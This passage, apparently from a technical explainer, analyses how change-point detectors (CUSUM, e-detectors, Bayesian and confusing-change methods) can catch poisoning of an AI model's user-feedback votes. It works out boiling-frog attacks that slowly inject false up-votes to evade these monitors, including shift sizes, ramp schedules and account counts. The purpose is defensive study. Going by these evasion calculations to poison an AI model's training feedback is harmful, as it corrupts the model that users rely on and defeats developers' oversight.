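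The remaining factor, P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁), depends on how often the developer expects changes. This is an assumption, not an alarm threshold, so setting it to one change per million votes doesn't guarantee one false alarm per million votes. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) lists the method's other requirements, including a specific statistical model and independent data within each run.

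The detector's memory use also grows, because each vote adds one more possible run length. A year of the assistant's feedback would produce about a million of them. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Adams and MacKay address this by discarding run lengths whose probability has become very small.

### A guarantee based on betting

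E-detectors make weaker assumptions about the votes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that they have a natural interpretation in terms of gambling. Imagine a gambler who stakes a new dollar before every vote and leaves all earlier stakes in play. An up-vote multiplies every stake by 0.75/0.70 = 1.071, and a down-vote multiplies it by 0.25/0.30 = 0.833. These are the ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds. If Lₙ is the multiplier for vote n, the gambler's total is:

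Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

If the chance of an up-vote is 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.071 + 0.3 × 0.833 = 1, so the bets break even on average. If the chance is lower, they lose money on average. The gambler's expected total therefore cannot exceed the amount staked, which is one dollar per vote. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $1 million, the gambler must have staked at least $1 million on average by then, so the false-alarm interval is at least a million votes.

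This argument requires only that the chance of an up-vote, given the votes so far, never exceeds 70%. The votes can depend on each other, and the chance can vary, say from 65% on one vote to 69% on the next. When votes are independent, the guarantee adds little delay. The Brownian approximation puts the delay in detecting a rise to 75% at about 1,360 votes, compared with 1,290 for a perfectly tuned CUSUM.

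Shin and colleagues also construct an e-detector from the best single stake instead of the total. This version is closer to CUSUM, but would take about 2,150 votes with the same guaranteed threshold. They recommend the total when the developer cannot calculate a tighter threshold.

They demonstrated the approach on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. Scoring margins vary from season to season in ways that are hard to model, so they assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They defined normal performance as an average margin of −1 or worse, looked for an improvement to at least +1, and required a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

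### Benchmarks from 2026

Two studies published in June 2026 compared several of these detectors, although neither used votes or included e-detectors.

To test drift detectors, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes at random points in seven real datasets. Most of the detectors monitored a model's error rate in predicting the data. The change most like a shift in approval made one type of outcome rarer.

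*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) tests change-point detectors on 174 series of software speed measurements in which 11 engineers had marked the changes by hand. Its main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected and has a maximum of 1.

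| Detector | Average rank out of 14, sudden change | Average rank out of 14, gradual change | Mozilla F1, default settings | Mozilla F1, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 4.1 | 6.8 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| CUSUM | 6.1 | 7.3 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Page-Hinkley | 11.6 | 9.7 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian online detection | Not tested | Not tested | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The ranks come from Cerqueira and colleagues and are for the outcome-frequency change. Across all types of change, they found SEED and STEPD the most consistent. Page-Hinkley did badly in their tests even after tuning, but it beat CUSUM and ADWIN at Mozilla.

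In Besbes and colleagues' tests, CUSUM with default settings did worse than a dummy detector that reported a change every 300 measurements, which scored 0.26. The proof that CUSUM is optimal assumes the right baseline and a specified change, so this result doesn't contradict it. The scoring also penalised slow detectors, because an alarm counted as correct only within five measurements of a marked change, whereas the CUSUM calculations above allow delays of hundreds or thousands of votes.

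Mozilla's existing method scored 0.71, higher than any tuned detector in the table. It compares measurements before a suspected change with 12 taken from that point onwards, so it waits for more evidence before raising an alarm. Its alarms were correct 99% of the time, but it found only 58% of the changes. A developer who doesn't need an immediate alarm could also wait for more evidence.

Neither benchmark gave every detector the same false-alarm interval, but *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) matched false alarms when it replaced its own detector with Page-Hinkley in a system that predicts interference. The two versions performed almost identically as long as the system kept its older data. The system's response to an alarm mattered more than the choice of detector. This is only one application, but it suggests that planning the response deserves more effort than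 choosing the algorithm.

Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffled each dataset to remove any changes already in it. Shuffling breaks up clusters of related observations too, so their results show how detectors behave when observations are close to independent, which they are less likely to be in a real feedback stream.

### Votes that arrive in groups

In an earlier example, the assistant's votes arrived in groups of ten, with everyone in a group voting alike. A CUSUM with the threshold of 8.69 would count each group as ten separate pieces of evidence. It would produce a false alarm roughly every 1,000 votes, or about three a day, instead of one per million votes.

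If the developer could identify the groups, it could fix this by counting each one as a single vote. A million votes would then be 100,000 groups. In the table of delays, a rise to 75% takes 910 groups to detect, or 9,100 votes, which would take just over three days to collect. The 11-hour delay calculated earlier depended on evidence that grouped votes don't contain.

In practice, developers don't know which votes are related, so they can average the votes over blocks of time, such as a day, and measure how much those averages vary during a quiet period. The detector then runs on the block averages, scaled by that variation. Blocks should last longer than most groups of related votes, but neighbouring blocks may still be related because responses to some events keep arriving for a long time.

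*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* used this method for its Page-Hinkley test. It averaged observations in blocks of 100, expressed each average in units of its usual variation, and subtracted a tolerance of 0.3. It set the alarm threshold at 10 using 20 recordings that contained no changes and were not used in the final evaluation. But the test could locate a change only to within a block of 100 observations, while the system's own detector worked with stretches of 15.

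### Accounts that vote repeatedly

Repeat voters cause a similar problem, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other. Suppose each week's 20,000 votes come from 4,000 accounts that vote five times each, and the correlation between two votes from the same account is 0.3. The variance of weekly approval is then larger than for independent votes by a factor of:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The 20,000 votes contain about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. Keeping one random vote per account would leave only 4,000. Averaging each account's votes, then averaging across accounts, keeps the information of all 9,100. It also prevents an account that casts hundreds of votes from moving the result more than any other account does.

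E-detectors do not solve this by themselves. Their guarantee holds only if the chance that the next vote is an up-vote, given the votes so far, is at most 70%. If enthusiastic users cast several votes in succession, a run of up-votes makes another up-vote more likely than usual, because the same user may still be voting. The gambler can then make money even though approval across all users hasn't changed.

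The condition is more reasonable for daily averages across accounts, because it then applies to the next day's approval rather than the next click. Shin and colleagues provide e-detectors for any quantity with fixed limits, such as an average that must lie between 0% and 100%. The developer can allow for harmless fluctuations by treating anything up to 70.5% as normal and looking for a rise to at least 72%. But if the same enthusiasts return every day, one day's approval still helps to predict the next, so the margin needs to cover that effect too.

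### Changes of unknown size

The assistant's developer cannot know in advance whether approval will rise to 71% or 75%. A CUSUM tuned to the wrong change can still detect the real one, but it can be very slow. The table shows the average detection delay, in votes, at a rate of one false alarm per million votes.

| Detector | Real rise to 75% | Real rise to 71% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 75% | 1,290 | 83,000 |
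| CUSUM tuned to 71% | 2,510 | 18,900 |
| Both, each allowed half of the false alarms | At most 1,410 | At most 21,800 |

The detector tuned to 75% does badly on the small rise because its sum tends to fall when approval is below 72.5%. Any alarm it eventually raises is due to chance. An attacker who knows the settings could exploit this by keeping the shift small.

Running both detectors makes each about 10% to 15% slower than a perfectly tuned one, but avoids the very long delay. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2014) shows that with M CUSUMs, a threshold of ln(Mγ) is high enough to keep the false-alarm interval at or above γ. Because M appears inside a logarithm, doubling the number of detectors adds only 0.69 to the threshold.

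E-detectors are simpler to combine. Shin and colleagues prove that the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the developer can tune one to each size of change, average their totals and keep the original alarm level. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that how many are needed depends on the alarm level and on how far normal data differ from the changes of interest.

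### Changes that build up gradually

All the delays so far assume that approval jumps to its new level. Suppose it instead rises steadily from 70% to 75% over five weeks. A CUSUM tuned to 75% tends to fall for the first two and a half weeks, although random variation will often carry it over the threshold before then. On average the alarm comes after about two weeks, when approval is close to 72%, compared with 11 hours for a sudden jump to 75%.

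A CUSUM tuned to 71% begins to climb once approval passes 70.5%, which takes only half a week. Including it in the set of detectors therefore helps catch gradual changes as well as small ones. The baseline must also stay fixed long enough for a gradual rise to show. If the developer recalculates it every week, a steady rise will never look larger than one point.

Cerqueira and colleagues found that most methods had more trouble detecting gradual changes than sudden ones, even with generous scoring. The researchers counted an alarm as correct if it came at any time during the transition or within a set period after it ended.

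### Errors in the baseline

A fixed baseline has to be accurate. If the developer estimates it from one week of 20,000 independent votes, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose normal approval is 70.3%, but the detector uses 70%. A CUSUM tuned to detect a rise to 71% will then raise a false alarm about every 150,000 votes instead of every million. Ten weeks of data reduce the typical error to 0.1 points, but even an error that small can halve the interval between false alarms.

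*TWIN* (2025) tested detectors that learn what is normal from a training period. In one set of simulations, that period was 100 observations, which would be far too short for the assistant because the approval rate in 100 votes typically differs from the true rate by 4.6 percentage points. When a long, quiet training period isn't available, the developer can look for larger changes or use an e-detector with a deliberately high limit for normal approval.

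### Two hundred detectors at once

If the developer ran a CUSUM on each of the assistant's 200 subjects, and each gave a false alarm every 50 weeks on average, together they would produce about four false alarms a week. To limit the whole set to one every 50 weeks, the developer would have to set each detector to average one every 10,000 weeks. At 100 votes per subject a week, that is one false alarm per million votes on a subject.

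The earlier calculation therefore applies to each subject, so detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in one subject takes about 1,290 votes, or 13 weeks. Without the correction, it would take about 430 votes, or just over four weeks. The developer could reduce the delay by accepting more false alarms, merging related subjects or combining evidence across series.

CUSUM works better on large changes in one subject. The strict weekly limit missed the attacker who added 60 up-votes to one subject in a week and raised its approval to 81%. If that attacker kept up the same rate, a CUSUM tuned to 81% would detect the change after just over 300 votes, or about two weeks. If the attacker stopped after the first week, the sum would reach only about half the threshold before ordinary votes lowered it again.

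## Slow poisoning that imitates drift

A detector that adds up evidence over many votes will eventually flag a small shift if its baseline stays fixed. A patient attacker can respond by making the shift even smaller. If the developer keeps updating the baseline, the attacker can also move it in small steps. This is called a boiling-frog attack, after the story that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough.

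### Boiling frogs in network traffic

The early experiments on slow poisoning involved internet traffic. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked an anomaly detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. Each week, the detector took 2,016 measurements of the traffic on 54 links, one every five minutes, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to summarise them in four typical patterns. The following week, it raised an alarm if the traffic strayed too far from every mixture of those patterns.

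The attacker controlled one hub and wanted to flood a target with traffic unnoticed. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent junk traffic along the same route, which trained the detector to treat large swings there as normal. Without junk traffic, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, each week's junk traffic became part of the next week's baseline, and the miss rate reached 50%.

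*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports the same trade-off. Boiling-frog attacks needed far less junk traffic and took only moderately longer. Knowledge of the network also helped the attacker. Of the two methods that Rubinstein and colleagues tested, the more effective one added most of its junk when the hub was already busy.

The junk traffic did no damage itself, but prepared the way for a later attack. Someone could do the same to the assistant. Suppose the developer raises an alarm when weekly approval differs from its recent average by more than three times its recent variation. Ordinary variation is 0.32 percentage points, so the limit is about 1 point. An attacker who works up to planting 500 up-votes every other week raises the measured variation to 0.49 points and the limit to about 1.5. A burst of 1,000 up-votes in one week would usually have triggered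 an alarm before, but would now usually go undetected.

The term "frog-boiling" comes from work on a different target. Some file-sharing programs estimate how long messages take to travel between two computers that have never been in contact. They place every computer on an imaginary map, based on delays that the computers report. Two groups of researchers showed that false reports could distort the map, and proposed discarding outliers. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012), work first presented at a conference in 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues defeated these filters and caused more disruption than the earlier attacks had. They concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such systems.

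### A water plant that seemed to resist

A decade later, an experiment in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) suggested the opposite. It used recordings from a small water treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests that the readings don't fit together as they normally do.

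The simulated attacker controlled one sensor and wanted the detector to accept a dangerous false reading, such as a low water level in a full tank. The detector was periodically retrained on recent readings, except those that had raised an alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai justified this rule by saying ordinary drift is gradual, which is also half of the timing hypothesis. The rule keeps a burst out of the training data but lets small steps in. The attacker therefore fed in a series of false readings, each slightly closer to the target.

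Even with full knowledge of the detector, the attacker succeeded with only four of ten attacks, and only after Kravchik and Shabtai had made the attacks smaller. Adding two related sensors to the detector blocked three of the four. The remaining attack needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold stopped it. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind are hard to manipulate.

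A year later, the same two researchers and a third colleague partly reversed this conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). This time, the detector learned from the latest readings and the most recent part of the old training data. A simple method that moved in steps from normal readings towards the target succeeded with six of seven attacks at every setting tested, and with the seventh at one setting. Two of the successful attacks had failed in 2020 with the same four sensors. The two studies simulated the attacks differently, so the change in training data may not be the only reason the results differ.

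In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any false reading. They considered such long attacks impractical, because natural drift would undo the poison's effect and a human operator would be more likely to notice. Many of the attacks in these tests also needed several times more false data than the original training set contained.

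Running two detectors side by side made poisoning harder. One examined stretches of 2 measurements and the other stretches of 22, and either could raise an alarm. For a large attack, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool the first detector alone, 5 to fool the second alone, and 62 to fool both.

These results apply only loosely to feedback. The level in a tank depends on how much water flows in and out, so a false level reading conflicts with accurate readings from other sensors. No physical law connects the assistant's approval rate to anything else the developer measures. A developer can look for statistical relationships, for example between approval and how often users rephrase a question, but those can also change without an attack.

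### The most damaging shift against a fixed baseline

When the baseline is fixed, a smaller shift does less harm per vote but takes longer to detect. In 2025, Ramtin and colleagues calculated which size does the most total damage, assuming the attacker knows the false-alarm interval γ. They defined damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the detection delay. For up-votes and down-votes, this is the number of up-votes in excess of what honest users would have given.

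Lorden's formula for the delay, ln γ / D, fails for very small shifts. For a shift of 0.05 points and one false alarm per million votes, it gives a delay of 23 million votes. That is impossible, because chance alone would cause an alarm after about a million. The approximations that Ramtin and colleagues derived in 2026 depend on γD, which is the average evidence that the shift would add to CUSUM's sum over one false-alarm interval if the sum had no floor or threshold:

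delay ≈ ln(γD) / D, if γD is large

delay ≈ γ, if γD is close to zero

The answer between these extremes comes from the exact CUSUM equations in the previous section. The table shows their solutions for the assistant with a false-alarm interval of one million votes, or 50 weeks.

| Shift in approval | γD | Average delay in votes | Time | Votes displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5,950 | 1,290 | 11 hours | 65 |
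| 1 point | 238 | 18,900 | 6.6 days | 189 |
| 0.15 points | 5.4 | 235,000 | 12 weeks | 352 |
| 0.05 points | 0.6 | 539,000 | 27 weeks | 270 |

Damage peaks at an intermediate shift size because smaller shifts do damage more slowly but take longer to detect. While the shift is fairly large, halving it makes the delay almost four times as long, so the total damage nearly doubles. But the delay can't exceed the false-alarm interval, so once it gets close, halving the shift again roughly halves the damage.

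For the assistant, the damage peaks at a shift of about 1.5/√γ, or 0.15 points, when the attacker displaces about 0.35√γ votes. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore roughly triples the worst-case damage, from 352 votes to about 1,110. Making them ten times more frequent cuts it to about 111, but causes a false alarm every five weeks.

Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker "covert" when the detection delay grows in proportion to the false-alarm interval. The most damaging shift is covert, with a delay equal to 23% of the interval. The developer would get an alarm after 12 weeks on average instead of 50, and a team used to a false alarm about once a year could easily dismiss it.

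### Assumptions behind the 352 votes

The calculation favours the developer because it assumes that votes are independent, that the developer knows the normal approval rate exactly, and that the detector is tuned to the attacker's shift. A CUSUM tuned to a one-point rise would take about 361,000 votes to detect a shift of 0.15 points, by which time the attacker would have displaced 542 votes. If honest votes arrived in groups of ten, as in the earlier example, even a perfectly tuned detector with the same false-alarm interval would let the attacker displace about 1,110.

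The limit also assumes that the shift is constant throughout. An attacker who varies it could do better or worse, and could stop before the alarm and resume later. The limit therefore applies to one continuous attack up to the first alarm, and the damage continues if the developer ignores that alarm.

The 2025 analysis treated the detector's input as a continuously moving quantity. The 2026 version shows that the same square-root law can hold for separate observations, as long as CUSUM's sum barely overshoots its threshold when it triggers an alarm. Ramtin and colleagues say this happens when observations can take only a limited set of values, such as up-votes and down-votes.

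The square root also depends on how harm relates to the shift. In the 2026 version, harm per observation is proportional to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, and the worst total is of order γ^(1−ρ). Harm proportional to the shift corresponds to ρ = 1/2. If training largely ignored weak signals, so that harm grew faster than the shift, ρ would be higher and slow attacks would gain less. With ρ = 3/4, making false alarms ten times rarer would multiply the worst total by only 1.8.

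To displace 352 votes, an attacker would need about 1,170 false up-votes, or about 100 a week for 12 weeks. Each extra up-vote adds only 0.3 to the excess because an average honest vote is already 70% likely to be positive. The total is more than the 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples that changed how a small model judged false headlines in the experiments by Hilel and colleagues. However, the false votes would make up only 0.5% of the assistant's feedback over that time, compared with 9% in the most diluted of those experiments.

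The limit also applies only to the series that the detector monitors. An attacker who casts 30 down-votes for every 70 up-votes doesn't change overall approval, so a CUSUM on approval doesn't limit the attack. The attack would still raise the number of votes. Applying the same theory to weekly totals gives a worst case of about 770 planted votes if honest votes are independent, and about 2,400 if they arrive in groups of ten. But few companies could use a fixed baseline for the number of votes, because they hope to gain users.

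### A baseline that moves with the attacker

A fixed approval baseline can also cause false alarms. If honest approval settles at 71%, a CUSUM that compares 70% with 71% will raise an alarm about once a week until someone changes the baseline. Developers can avoid this by re-estimating the baseline from recent data, but the square-root limit then no longer holds.

Suppose the assistant's developer compares each week's approval with the week before. The difference between two weekly figures typically varies by 0.46 points by chance, so a limit of three standard errors is about 1.37 points. An attacker now raises approval by 0.3 points a week:

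1. In any one week, the rise must be boosted by chance to exceed the limit. The extra 1.07 points needed are about 2.3 standard errors, which has a probability of just under 1%.
2. Over 20 weeks, the probability of at least one alarm is roughly 17%. With no attack, the same rule would give an alarm for a rise about 3% of the time.
3. With a probability of roughly 83%, approval reaches 76% without any alarm.

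The attacker begins with about 200 false up-votes a week and ends with 5,000, for a total of about 49,000. These displace about 14,600 votes, roughly 40 times the worst case for a perfectly tuned CUSUM with a fixed baseline. Even without perfect tuning, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline that compared 70% with 71% would usually raise an alarm early enough to stop the attack, in about the fourth week, when approval was only about a point above normal.

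The attack is easier to detect from the number of votes. The weekly total grows from 20,000 to 25,000, in steps of 200 to 310 votes. A three-standard-error limit on the weekly change would have a better than even chance of catching at least one step if honest votes were independent, but about a 9% chance if they arrived in groups of ten.

Some moving baselines, such as ADWIN's, adjust only when the detector reports a change. If nobody investigates that report, the level the attacker has reached becomes the new baseline.

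### Tolerated drift is the attacker's allowance

The weekly rule fails because it accepts any sequence of small changes, however far they go in total. Any monitor that accepts honest approval rising by d points a week must also accept an attack that produces the same rise. After k weeks, the attacker has moved approval by kd points. At 0.3 points a week, that is 15.6 points in a year.

The obvious response is to make d smaller. The panel surveys discussed earlier suggest that lasting changes of mind might move approval by only about 0.01 points a week. An attacker held to that pace would gain about half a point a year. But such a limit would be slow to enforce. The weekly figure varies by 0.32 points through chance alone, so it would take about 48 weeks to distinguish a steady rise of 0.02 points a week from one of 0.01 with a margin of three standard errors.

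A strict limit also flags many honest changes. A product update or a new group of users can move approval by several points within days, as the GPT-4o protest suggests. If the developer resets the baseline after every such event, an attacker can try to hide a larger step in the reset.

Using two baselines helps, much as using two detectors did in the water plant experiments. The assistant's developer could compare each week's approval with the previous week's and with the level ten weeks earlier. The attack of 0.3 points a week would move approval by 3 points over ten weeks, more than twice the limit. To keep the risk of detection per comparison as low as before, the attacker would have to slow down to 0.03 points a week and take 200 weeks to move approval by 6 points.

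Genuine drift of 0.3 points a week would also set off the longer comparison. The developer would then have to find out why approval had changed, since drift and slow poisoning would change it by the same amount at the same speed.

### When no test can work

A more sophisticated detector might seem able to find a difference that weekly averages miss. It can do so only if there is a difference in the data. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the developer records during some honest drift, including the votes, their times, the accounts and the subjects. Let Q be the distribution of the same records during an attack. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event A:

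TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same records.

Any test, however complicated, amounts to choosing which records will cause an alarm. Call that set of records A. The probability of a false alarm is P(A), and the probability of detecting the attack is Q(A). Their difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, so:

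probability of detection ≤ probability of a false alarm + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.1 and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it can detect the attack at most 15% of the time. If the distance is zero, the detection and false alarm rates are equal, so the developer could do just as well by raising alarms at random. A trained classifier has the same limit, because it is also a way of choosing A.

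If the developer wants a low false-alarm rate for a range of honest changes, the inequality applies to each of them, so the attacker only has to match whichever is easiest to copy. The more kinds of honest change a monitor tolerates, the more options the attacker has. The argument about the weekly allowance d therefore extends to accounts, subjects and every other property of the votes.

To pass as honest drift, an attack has to match more than approval. Suppose that 10% of honest votes come from new accounts, that votes are independent, and that the attack differs from honest drift only in this share. To keep the total variation distance for one week's votes at 0.1, the attacker has to match the share to within about 0.05 percentage points, or 11 votes in 20,000. Over 20 weeks, the error would have to stay within about two votes a week, because small errors accumulate.

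This calculation exaggerates the developer's advantage because it assumes that the share of new accounts among honest users never changes. If that share normally varies between 8% and 12%, the attacker has much more room to go undetected. Still, each additional property the developer records is another one the attacker has to match, often without being able to see its normal values.

The limit applies only to the data being compared. An attacker cannot plant answers from a trusted panel, for instance, so those answers would differ between honest drift and an attack even if the ordinary votes did not.

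### The cost of a convincing imitation

An attack that is impossible to detect in theory may still be too expensive to carry out. The first cost is time. The fastest attack that stays within Liu and colleagues' limits on how steeply the count can rise and fall has a peak of at least:

c = √(2NΔt · S₁S₂ / (S₁ + S₂))

Here N is the number of planted votes, Δt is the width of a time bin, and S₁ and S₂ are the steepest normal rise and fall. For the earlier example of 696 votes planted in about 12 hours, the formula gives a peak of 118 extra votes in one hour, on top of the usual 119. The hourly count roughly doubles without ever changing unusually fast.

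Limiting how many votes the attacker can add per hour delays the attack far more than limiting how quickly that hourly number can rise. At no more than 10 added votes an hour, about the usual hourly variation, the 696 votes take about 70 hours. Adding four times as many votes would take almost four times as long under this limit, but only twice as long if just the rate of increase were limited. Checking against fixed baselines over longer periods slows the attacker further.

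HoloScope, Liu and colleagues' system, also treats a sudden drop as evidence, because fraudsters usually stop abruptly once they have finished. If the attacker in the 20-week attack on a moving baseline stops when approval reaches 76%, it falls back to 70% the following week, more than four times the limit of 1.37 points. To avoid that alarm, the attacker must reduce the false votes as slowly as they were added, which takes nearly 20 more weeks and about 44,000 more votes. An attacker who has already changed the model may not care about being found out, but the developer would still learn from a late alarm that recent feedback needs checking.

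The attacker also needs many accounts. If honest users each cast five votes a week, planting 5,000 votes a week at the same rate takes 1,000 accounts. With fewer accounts, each one would be unusually active. Reusing the same accounts for many targets creates the overlaps that lockstep detectors are built to find.

Liu and colleagues tested how far an attacker could reduce these overlaps by using more accounts. They added 200 false ratings to each of 200 products in several real datasets and varied the number of accounts from 200 to 20,000. On beer reviews, HoloScope scored above 90% on a combined measure of precision and coverage until the attacker used more than 6,000 accounts. The best of the other methods scored below 50% with 600 accounts. Results varied between datasets, and on Amazon electronics reviews, HoloScope stayed above 90% only up to about 2,000 accounts.

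These tests probably overstate how well HoloScope would detect slow poisoning. Liu and colleagues timed the false ratings to resemble a surge, so the system could use the surge as well as the overlap between accounts to detect them. An attacker who spread the ratings over months would remove much of that surge.

Breadth can be the hardest property to copy. Suppose the attacker wants the assistant to repeat one falsehood and adds 60 up-votes a week to one of its 200 subjects, as in the earlier example. To make this look like a general rise in approval, the attacker would have to do the same for every other subject. That would take 12,000 false votes a week, most of which would do nothing to spread the falsehood.

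The attacker could save this effort by imitating a narrow honest change, such as growing satisfaction with answers about one new product. Whether that works depends on what the developer can check. A rise in approval is less convincing if the answers have not improved, the product has not changed, and the accounts involved have no history of interest in it.

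## Finding the cause of a detected change

An alarm means that recent votes no longer fit the baseline. Preference drift, a product update, an influx of new users and false votes can each cause an alarm, and the developer has to work out which it was before the model learns from those votes. Statisticians have tried to build detectors that ignore harmless changes. These work well when someone can describe the harmless changes in advance, but that is difficult when the changes are in users' opinions. Without such a description, the developer has to gather more evidence after the alarm.

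### Detecting one change and ignoring another

*Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) considers a stream that changes once, in either a "bad" or a "confusing" way. Only a bad change should cause an alarm. An alarm is false if it comes before any change or after a confusing one, and the average time to a false alarm must be at least γ in both cases.

Suppose the assistant's approval rate is normally 70%, an attack would raise it to 75%, and a planned improvement would raise it to 80%. The developer could run a CUSUM that compares the attack with normal votes, or one that compares the attack with the improvement. The table shows each sum's average change per vote.

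| Actual approval | Attack compared with normal (75% against 70%) | Attack compared with improvement (75% against 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, nothing has changed | −0.0064 | +0.0218 |
| 75%, attack | +0.0062 | +0.0074 |
| 80%, improvement | +0.0187 | −0.0070 |

Neither sum is enough on its own, because the first rises even faster after the improvement than after an attack, and the second rises when nothing has happened. Plain CUSUM fails here because an attack moves the measurements to a level between the normal one and the harmless one. Chen and colleagues simulated the same arrangement with measurements that averaged 0 before any change, 0.5 after a bad change and 1 after a harmless, or "confusing", change.

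In other arrangements, one CUSUM is enough. If the harmless change lowered approval to 65%, the comparison with normal votes would work because its sum would fall. If the attack raised approval to 80% and the improvement raised it to 76%, a CUSUM comparing 80% with 76% would fall both with normal votes and after the improvement.

Running both sums from the start and waiting until both have crossed their thresholds doesn't solve the problem. The second sum climbs for as long as approval stays at 70%, so after a quiet month it is far above its threshold. When the improvement arrives, the first sum soon crosses too and the detector raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this:

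- **S-CuSum** (successive CUSUM) runs only the first sum until it crosses its threshold. It then starts the second sum from zero, and raises an alarm if that crosses too.
- **J-CuSum** (joint CUSUM) runs both sums together, but resets the second to zero whenever the first returns to zero. It raises an alarm once both have crossed.

Before any change, the first sum keeps returning to zero, so the second sum in J-CuSum has little time to build up. After the improvement, the second sum tends to fall and rarely reaches its threshold.

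Setting both thresholds to ln γ keeps false alarms rare enough in both procedures. For large γ, the average delay after a bad change is then at most about:

ln γ / D(bad‖normal) + ln γ / D(bad‖confusing)

With γ at one million votes, this is about 4,100 votes (2,240 + 1,870), which the assistant collects in a day and a half. A plain CUSUM, which doesn't have to ignore the improvement, needs 2,240 votes by the same approximation. J-CuSum has the same theoretical bound as S-CuSum, but it was faster in all of Chen and colleagues' simulations, which averaged 60 runs per setting.

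### What the developer must know beforehand

Both procedures require the exact distribution of votes in all three conditions. Suppose the improvement raises approval to only 76%, but the developer has set the detector for 80%. The second sum then climbs, and the detector reports an attack. With these settings, it treats any lasting level between 72.5% and 77.6% as an attack. It also misses an attack that raises approval to 80%, because that is the level expected from the improvement.

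Recording more about each vote can help distinguish an attack from a genuine change. In an earlier example, 5,000 false up-votes from new accounts raised approval to 76%, the same level as a genuine rise. A CUSUM can score each vote by its direction and the age of the account, so that an up-vote from a new account scores +1.30 and every other vote scores −0.22. The average score is +0.17 during the attack and −0.11 during the genuine rise, so one CUSUM would detect the attack after roughly 80 votes and usually raise no alarm during the rise. But this depends on knowing that the attacker will use new accounts.

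### When both changes can happen

Chen and colleagues assume that only one kind of change occurs. In practice, an attack might begin a week before or after a product update. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, allow the two kinds of change to occur in either order. Their example is a motor whose vibrations change both when its load changes (the nuisance change) and when a bearing fails (the critical change).

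Their method uses four distributions. For the assistant, f would describe normal votes, fₙ votes after an update, g votes during an attack, and gₙ votes during an attack after an update. For each possible starting point k in a window of recent votes, the detector calculates:

Λ(k, t) = max{∏ g(xᵢ), ∏ gₙ(xᵢ)} / maxⱼ{∏ f(xᵢ) before j × ∏ fₙ(xᵢ) from j onwards}

The products cover votes k to t. The numerator measures how well an attack explains these votes, and the denominator measures the fit of the best explanation without an attack, which may include an update at any moment j. The detector raises an alarm if the logarithm of the ratio reaches a threshold b for any k. Lau and Tay prove that the false-alarm interval is at least eᵇ/2, no matter when the update happens.

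They also prove that the method is close to the fastest possible for long false-alarm intervals, as long as a critical change does not look too much like a nuisance change. The assistant's votes could easily violate this condition. Suppose an update raises approval from 70% to 73%, while an attack without an update raises it from 70% to 75%. Because 75% is closer to 73% than to 70%, the detector needs enough votes to distinguish 75% from 73%. At one false alarm per million votes, the delay could be about 14,000 votes, or five days.

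A simpler approach is to look for either change and, if the one detected seems to be the update, reset the baseline and start again. Lau and Tay found that this was slower, because a mistake in the first stage carries over into the second. In the example, the monitor might mistake the attack for the update and begin comparing 78% with 73%. At 75%, the sum for that comparison tends to fall, so the monitor could miss the attack altogether.

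Lau and Tay also tested their method on real motor recordings, which they joined to create load changes and bearing failures. It beat the alternatives by only one to four measurements, because a damaged bearing vibrates so differently from a healthy one. They learned each of the four distributions from 12,000 measurements. Few developers have that many confirmed false votes, let alone separate collections from before and after an update.

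One version of the method relaxes this requirement by estimating the size of the critical change from the data, but the developer still has to specify the nuisance change. An A/B test before release can provide a reasonable estimate for a product update, but it can't measure how users' preferences will change next month.

### A detector trained to ignore attacks

Korycki and Krawczyk wanted a detector that needs no description of the drift or the attack. They relied on the assumption that drift spreads while attacks stay rare and may be periodic, and they considered equal amounts of valid and adversarial data "highly unlikely".

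Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of its data. It works in four steps:

1. The network receives a batch of 25 to 100 items and tries to reconstruct each item and its label from the compressed description.
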